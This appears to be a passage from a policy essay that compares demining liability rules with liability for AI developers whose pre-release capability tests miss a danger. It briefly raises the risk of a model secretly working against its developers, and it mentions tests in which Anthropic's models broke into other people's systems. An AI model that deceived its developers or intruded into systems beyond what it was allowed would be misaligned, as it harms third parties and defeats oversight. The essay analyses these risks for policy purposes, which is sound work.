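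By that stage, inability arguments would have failed for most dangerous capabilities. The company would have to show that even a major government's hackers could not steal the weights, and that the model was not secretly working against its developers. Both would be very difficult in the time available. Suppose the best evidence reduced the chance that the model was treacherous to 4 per cent, and the target was 0.2 per cent. The company would need further evidence that was about 21 times more likely to appear if the model was safe than if it was treacherous.

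A company that could not justify the claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability would have to pause, possibly for years, while its competitors continued. Leaders who believe their company is more careful than its rivals might reasonably conclude that pausing would make the world less safe. A company that intended to pause could publish a precise commitment and ask its employees to hold it to that, but none of the leading companies appears to have done so.

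Companies sometimes act on doubts about a model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra. But adding safeguards or slowing a release is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing for several years, so these cases are only weak evidence that a company would accept a long pause. This doubt applies less to a modest claim, with an expiry date, that a particular model can't do a particular thing, because companies can often support that claim without giving up much.

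If the company would release the model whatever the tests found, finding a dangerous capability would not change that decision or prevent any harm through it, so under the stopping rule even the most thorough search has no value for the decision. The search could still be valuable if its results led someone else to act. Evaluators who expect the company to release the model regardless should therefore favour tests whose bad results would convince outsiders, such as a working attack on a realistic network, over tests that are useful only for completing a safety case.

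## Responsibility when a cleared area or an assessed model proves dangerous

Even a thorough search will sometimes miss something. If a farmer's tractor sets off a mine in a cleared field, the deminers may owe the farmer nothing, even if the mine was well within the depth they had promised to search. In mine action, liability normally depends on whether someone broke an agreed procedure, and a missed mine doesn't prove that anyone did. If everyone followed the procedure, the state bears the remaining liability.

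The principle appears in UNMAS's *Land Release* (2009), the international standard on which countries base their own. If an investigation shows that an organisation applied the agreed process properly, it is in principle not liable for a missed item or an accident. It is in principle liable for an accident caused by a missed item if the investigation shows any of these:

- misconduct that was wilful, criminal or reckless, or gross negligence
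- a lack of proper accreditation for the work
- a wilful breach of national policy or standards
- gross procedural errors, or a gross departure from the agreed process

This leaves a gap. A deminer who forgets to recheck one strip has not applied the process properly, but a court might not call the mistake gross. Under another UNMAS principle, an organisation can be liable for injuries only while it is "directly, and currently, responsible" for the area. Read literally, this would free even a grossly negligent team from liability as soon as it handed over the land. UNMAS leaves national authorities to settle such questions in their own policies.

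UNMAS holds the state responsible for victims on all contaminated land, including land that surveyors cancelled and land that nobody knew was contaminated. By accepting a field, the government implies that it considers the remaining risk tolerably low. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* describes the operator as responsible for the land only while it works there, until it hands the land and its records back to the state. The official who signs the certificate does so for the state and takes on no personal liability.

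### Four national rules

*Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks*, a 2025 GICHD brief, compares the rules in Jordan, Laos, Lebanon and Mozambique. In Jordan, the deminers' responsibility ends and liability passes to the government when the national demining committee formally accepts the land. Before that, the deminers must supply records and the results of internal and external quality checks.

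The Laotian standard requires an organisation to clear land again if a formal investigation confirms that its clearance fell short of the requirements, provided the organisation is still operating. A victim who wants compensation has to rely on national law or on the contract.

In Lebanon, organisations that can document all reasonable effort are liable only if an independent investigation finds that they departed from the land release process or engaged in misconduct.

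Mozambique's rule is nearly the reverse of Jordan's. The national demining institute accepts no residual liability, so the organisation that cleared the land remains responsible for the quality of its work. National law and the organisation's contracts determine whether it would have to pay. The rule is hard to reconcile with UNMAS's principle that the state is ultimately responsible, but Mozambique's standard dates from 2002, seven years before UNMAS published that principle in its land release standard.

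GICHD's table gives two conflicting versions of the Lebanese rule. Under the second, an organisation is liable only if it worked without accreditation, so an accredited team that skipped half a field would be liable under the first version but not the second. Lack of accreditation is one of UNMAS's four grounds for liability, so the second version probably leaves out the other three by mistake.

Other evidence supports the broader version. According to GICHD's *Completion and Beyond* (2020), a case study of Lebanon, any organisation can be liable if its negligence contributed to an accident, and can be sued for breaking its operating procedures. The brief relies on the 2020 edition of the national standard. The current edition, the Lebanon Mine Action Center's *Guide for Land Release* (2023), requires everyone who releases land, including the national authority, to demonstrate all reasonable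 effort. This requirement also fits the broader version, but it doesn't settle who pays when the effort falls short.

Lebanon also limits how long the operator is responsible. For up to two months after LMAC accepts a completion report, its teams inspect the site, and the operator must clear it again if they find the work inadequate. After that the government is responsible, and a victim sues whichever of the two was responsible at the time of the accident. It is unclear whether an operator would have to pay if its carelessness were discovered in the third month. LMAC (2024) reported that it was working with GICHD on a liability study, so the Lebanese authorities may also have considered the matter unsettled.

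### What happens after an accident

GICHD's brief includes a decision chart for accident reports. When the farmer's tractor hits the mine, the authority fills in any details missing from the report and compares it with the national database. The database shows that deminers had released the field, so the authority investigates whether the accident was related to a failure to meet the agreed standard or procedure (a nonconformity).

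Suppose the deminers' records show that they used a detector that had failed its morning test. That is a nonconformity, and the authority has to restore confidence in the released land, perhaps by having it searched again. If the records show no such failure, there was still a mine where nobody expected one, so the authority considers the chart's further questions about whether the accident reveals an unknown contaminated area, whether people have found other items nearby, and whether the risk of continuing to use the land is tolerable. Depending on the answers, the authority may need to survey and clear more land or restrict how people use the land. It also coordinates support for victims with other ministries.

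The findings on fault therefore determine only part of what the authority has to do. It may need to fence off a field even if nobody did anything wrong, and a farmer who has lost a leg needs help whether or not anyone was at fault.

### Two court claims in Lebanon

The Lebanese case study found two legal claims, with few details of either. In one, the court found LMAC not liable to a victim who had sued. The accident had happened outside the area then known to be contaminated, and there had been no negligence. LMAC still had an NGO clear the land. In the other, the court dismissed a family's claim for damages from LMAC because the operator had received the task and cleared the area only after the victim's accident.

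Neither case tested the rule that protects deminers, because neither accident happened on land they had already cleared. If an accident did happen on cleared land, the defendant would have to show that they had made all reasonable effort at that site, but Lebanese law does not explicitly define injured people's rights or remedies.

The two cases do show a weakness on the state's side. UNMAS's principle covers victims in areas that nobody knew were contaminated, and the Lebanese government took full responsibility for the impact of mines in a 2007 decree. Yet neither claim against the state's mine action centre succeeded. Two cases are too few to show how the system usually treats victims, who may also get help without going to court. But a general promise of state responsibility may do little for a victim unless a law turns it into a right to compensation.

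### A model that turns out to be above its threshold

In a hypothetical case, a developer and a regulator agree on a procedure for testing whether a model can take over company networks. The threshold is 50 per cent on a set of exercises. The model scores 32 per cent, the regulator accepts the result, and the developer releases the model on its own servers. Nine months later, university researchers get the same model to score 58 per cent. By then criminals have used it to shut down a hospital's network, at a cost of $40 million.

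There are two versions of this story. In one, the developer did everything the procedure required, but the procedure did not include the kind of training that the researchers used. In the other, the procedure required that training and the developer skipped it to meet a release date. The four national rules would treat the developer like this:

| Rule | Developer followed the procedure | Developer skipped a step |
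|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Not liable, because the regulator accepted the result | Also not liable |
| Laos | Nothing to repair under the standard | Must repeat the tests properly; the hospital needs another legal basis for its claim |
| Lebanon | Not liable, if it can document its effort | Liable, or on the narrower version liable only if unlicensed |
| Mozambique | Still responsible, but payment depends on national law and contracts | The same, though the hospital's case is stronger |

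Jordan's rule works only if the regulator properly checks the result before accepting it. If the regulator only reads the developer's report, the developer loses nothing by skipping the training.

The Laotian remedy of clearing a field again makes the land safer, but testing a model again only gives a better idea of what the model can do. To reduce the danger, the developer then has to restrict or withdraw the model, if that is still possible.

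Investigators would have an advantage over those in demining because a developer can keep the exact weights it tested, whereas a ploughed field no longer shows how it was searched. If investigators rerun the agreed procedure and also get about 32 per cent, the procedure was too weak, but if they get 55 per cent, the developer probably left something out.

The hospital is worst off if the developer did nothing wrong. In mine action, one rule protects careful deminers from liability, and a second makes the state responsible for any harm they are not liable for. If a legislature copied only the first rule for AI, the hospital would bear the cost of the attack.

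### Whether following the procedure should be enough

The best argument for protecting people who followed the procedure is that fear of liability can prevent useful work. GICHD warns that officials who fear lawsuits may hesitate to accept released land, and farmers can't use fields that officials refuse. Protection also makes it easier for deminers to be open about what they have not done.

The charity MAG spent 1,326 hours searching for cluster munitions near the Lebanese village of Blate, but part of the area hit by the strike lay in a deep ravine. Deminers would have had to abseil into it in protective gear, and the time and training would have been taken away from clearing land that more people used. MAG marked the ravine as contaminated, both on the ground and on its maps, and the Lebanon Mine Action Center made it a separate, low-priority task. If MAG had been liable for anything left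 in the ravine, it might have refused the whole job or been less frank about where it had stopped searching.

An AI developer may face a similar choice when it discovers after release that one of its tests was faulty. It can publish the mistake and warn its users if it expects to be liable only for breaking the procedure, but its lawyers may advise it to keep quiet if it expects to be liable for every harm the model causes.

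The main counterargument is that people will do whatever protects them legally, which may not make anyone safer. Deminers in Lebanon rely on documents for legal protection, so a team has a reason to complete the forms even when it searches badly. In a 2024 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Gabriel Weil made this point about an earlier California bill. He wanted AI companies to ask how to make their systems safe, not just "what boxes they have to check".

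Protection from liability can also discourage testing. In the earlier example of a further search that cost 5 units and was worth 12 to society, a protected developer has no financial reason to run the search unless the procedure requires it. The developer may even have a reason to avoid the search, since it might find a dangerous capability.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm whether or not it was at fault, so it would have the full 12 units' worth of reason to search. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a model bill in July that would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm. The bill would treat developing and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, which in American law is one whose risks are high even when people take care. A developer could not escape liability by arguing that its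 model had acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Victims could sue directly, and contracts that shift the cost to others would be void.

But a company can't pay more than it has. If the harm would be 1,000 units and the company is worth only 300, the search is worth 3.6 units to the company, less than the search costs. Strict liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters unless the law also requires insurance, and insurers may be unwilling to cover a catastrophe that nobody can price.

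Separating punishment from compensation would help. A developer who followed a good procedure and promptly reported its mistake could avoid fines but still have to pay the hospital. Disclosing the mistake would still be expensive, but concealing it could cost more, because the harm would continue and a court could add a penalty for the delay.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, as drafted, could protect a developer from liability even after an incident that killed or seriously injured 100 people or caused $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer must have published safety, security and transparency reports and must not have caused the incident intentionally or recklessly. Deminers have to follow a process that a public authority has approved, which is much harder than publishing a report about a weak test.

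### Who made the hazard

A more basic objection to applying the deminers' rule to AI developers is that deminers remove a danger other people created, while a developer creates the model it assesses. Deminers who clear 99 of the 100 mines in a field do a great deal of good, and if fear of lawsuits kept them away, all 100 would remain. If the same fear stops a developer from releasing a dangerous model, the public avoids that danger.

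A developer could answer that its model also does a lot of good, and that attackers may already have similar models. The benefits are a reason to allow the release, but they don't justify making the hospital pay for the harm. A company that profits from a model can usually spread the cost of the model's accidents across its customers. If attackers already have similar models, this one may add less harm, and a court could take that into account when deciding what the developer owes.

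Some demining organisations are commercial companies, so profit alone doesn't separate demining from AI development. The greater difference is that the people who laid the mines have usually gone or will never pay. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions therefore require each state to clear its own territory, and GICHD points out that they don't deal with liability at all. This makes them a poor guide to responsibility for an AI model whose developer is known and still selling it.

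Outside evaluators resemble deminers more closely. METR and SecureBio look for dangers in models that other organisations built, and they can't withdraw a model or collect the profits from it. If they had to pay for every capability they missed, either few would take the work or they would declare every model dangerous. It makes sense to protect them from liability if they follow an agreed procedure and are honest about its limits. The developer should then carry the remaining risk, as the state does in mine action.

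A public authority has to sign off on deminers' work, whereas AI developers have mostly decided for themselves whether their evidence is good enough. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked the US Senate to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that the government could run the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. That might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

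This is beginning to change. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

A government can approve a model without becoming liable for it, though. If it took over liability for every model it approved, taxpayers would be insuring private companies. Taxpayers have a better reason to bear the risk of a cleared field, because otherwise nobody would clear it in many cases.

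Users may deserve some responsibility. In GICHD's scheme, a landowner accepts land on stated terms, such as the depth of clearance, and may be liable for breaking the rules that apply to it. If a company connects a model to tools that the developer's assessment expressly excluded, it seems fair to hold the company responsible for the consequences, but only if the developer stated the limits clearly enough for a customer to notice them.

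### How AI law treats an honest mistake

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models, and report serious safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the act matters well beyond the state.

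The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer ran far too few trials to support its claim, a court might well find the claim unreasonable, even if the developer sincerely believed it. Lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. That is small for a leading AI company, and a penalty does not compensate victims.

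Congress could also suspend these duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft from June, the Great American AI Act, that would override for three years state laws specifically regulating AI model development. The three main bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. A company that tested its model competently but reached the wrong conclusion would have a good defence. Following the Code of Practice would help show that its testing was competent.

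Compensation is less certain in Europe, where the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. One difficulty is assigning responsibility when several companies build, adapt and use the same system. Another is harm that a model causes during testing, before it goes on sale.

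Part of the gap should close on 9 December, the deadline for member states to apply a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of fault, but it can generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test is stricter than honesty, because a developer would have to show that the best available methods, not just its own, would have missed the problem. However, the directive mainly protects individuals, so it would help an injured patient more than the hospital. The patient would also have to persuade a court that helping a criminal makes a model defective.

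The US Federal Trade Commission is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry has not yet established wrongdoing by either company.

Under American consumer law, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes it, and the claim can be deceptive even if the company believed it. For a claim that a model lacks a capability, that basis would be the tests. A company that had run good tests and reported their limits would be in a strong legal position even if the claim later proved false. Its position would be much weaker if its internal assessment had been less confident than its public statement. But this law protects consumers from misleading claims, so it may not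 cover a technical report that few customers read.

The draft SAFE AI Act would go further than any of these. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the act would bring civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and quotes Jacobs's objection that "the companies write their own rules". According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

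As described, the liability clause depends on what the model did, so an honest assessment before release would probably be no defence. The clause seems to fit the hacking tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other people's systems. It fits the hospital case much less well, because criminals attacked on purpose and the model only helped them. Inability arguments are mostly about this kind of misuse, so the clause might not apply to many of the harms that a mistaken claim of inability would allow.

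A separate proposal, the AI LEAD Act, might cover the hospital. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court when a system causes harm. The hospital would probably still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect contributed to the attack. The university's score of 58 per cent would be useful evidence that the developer had underestimated its model, but it wouldn't prove that the criminals needed the model to get in.
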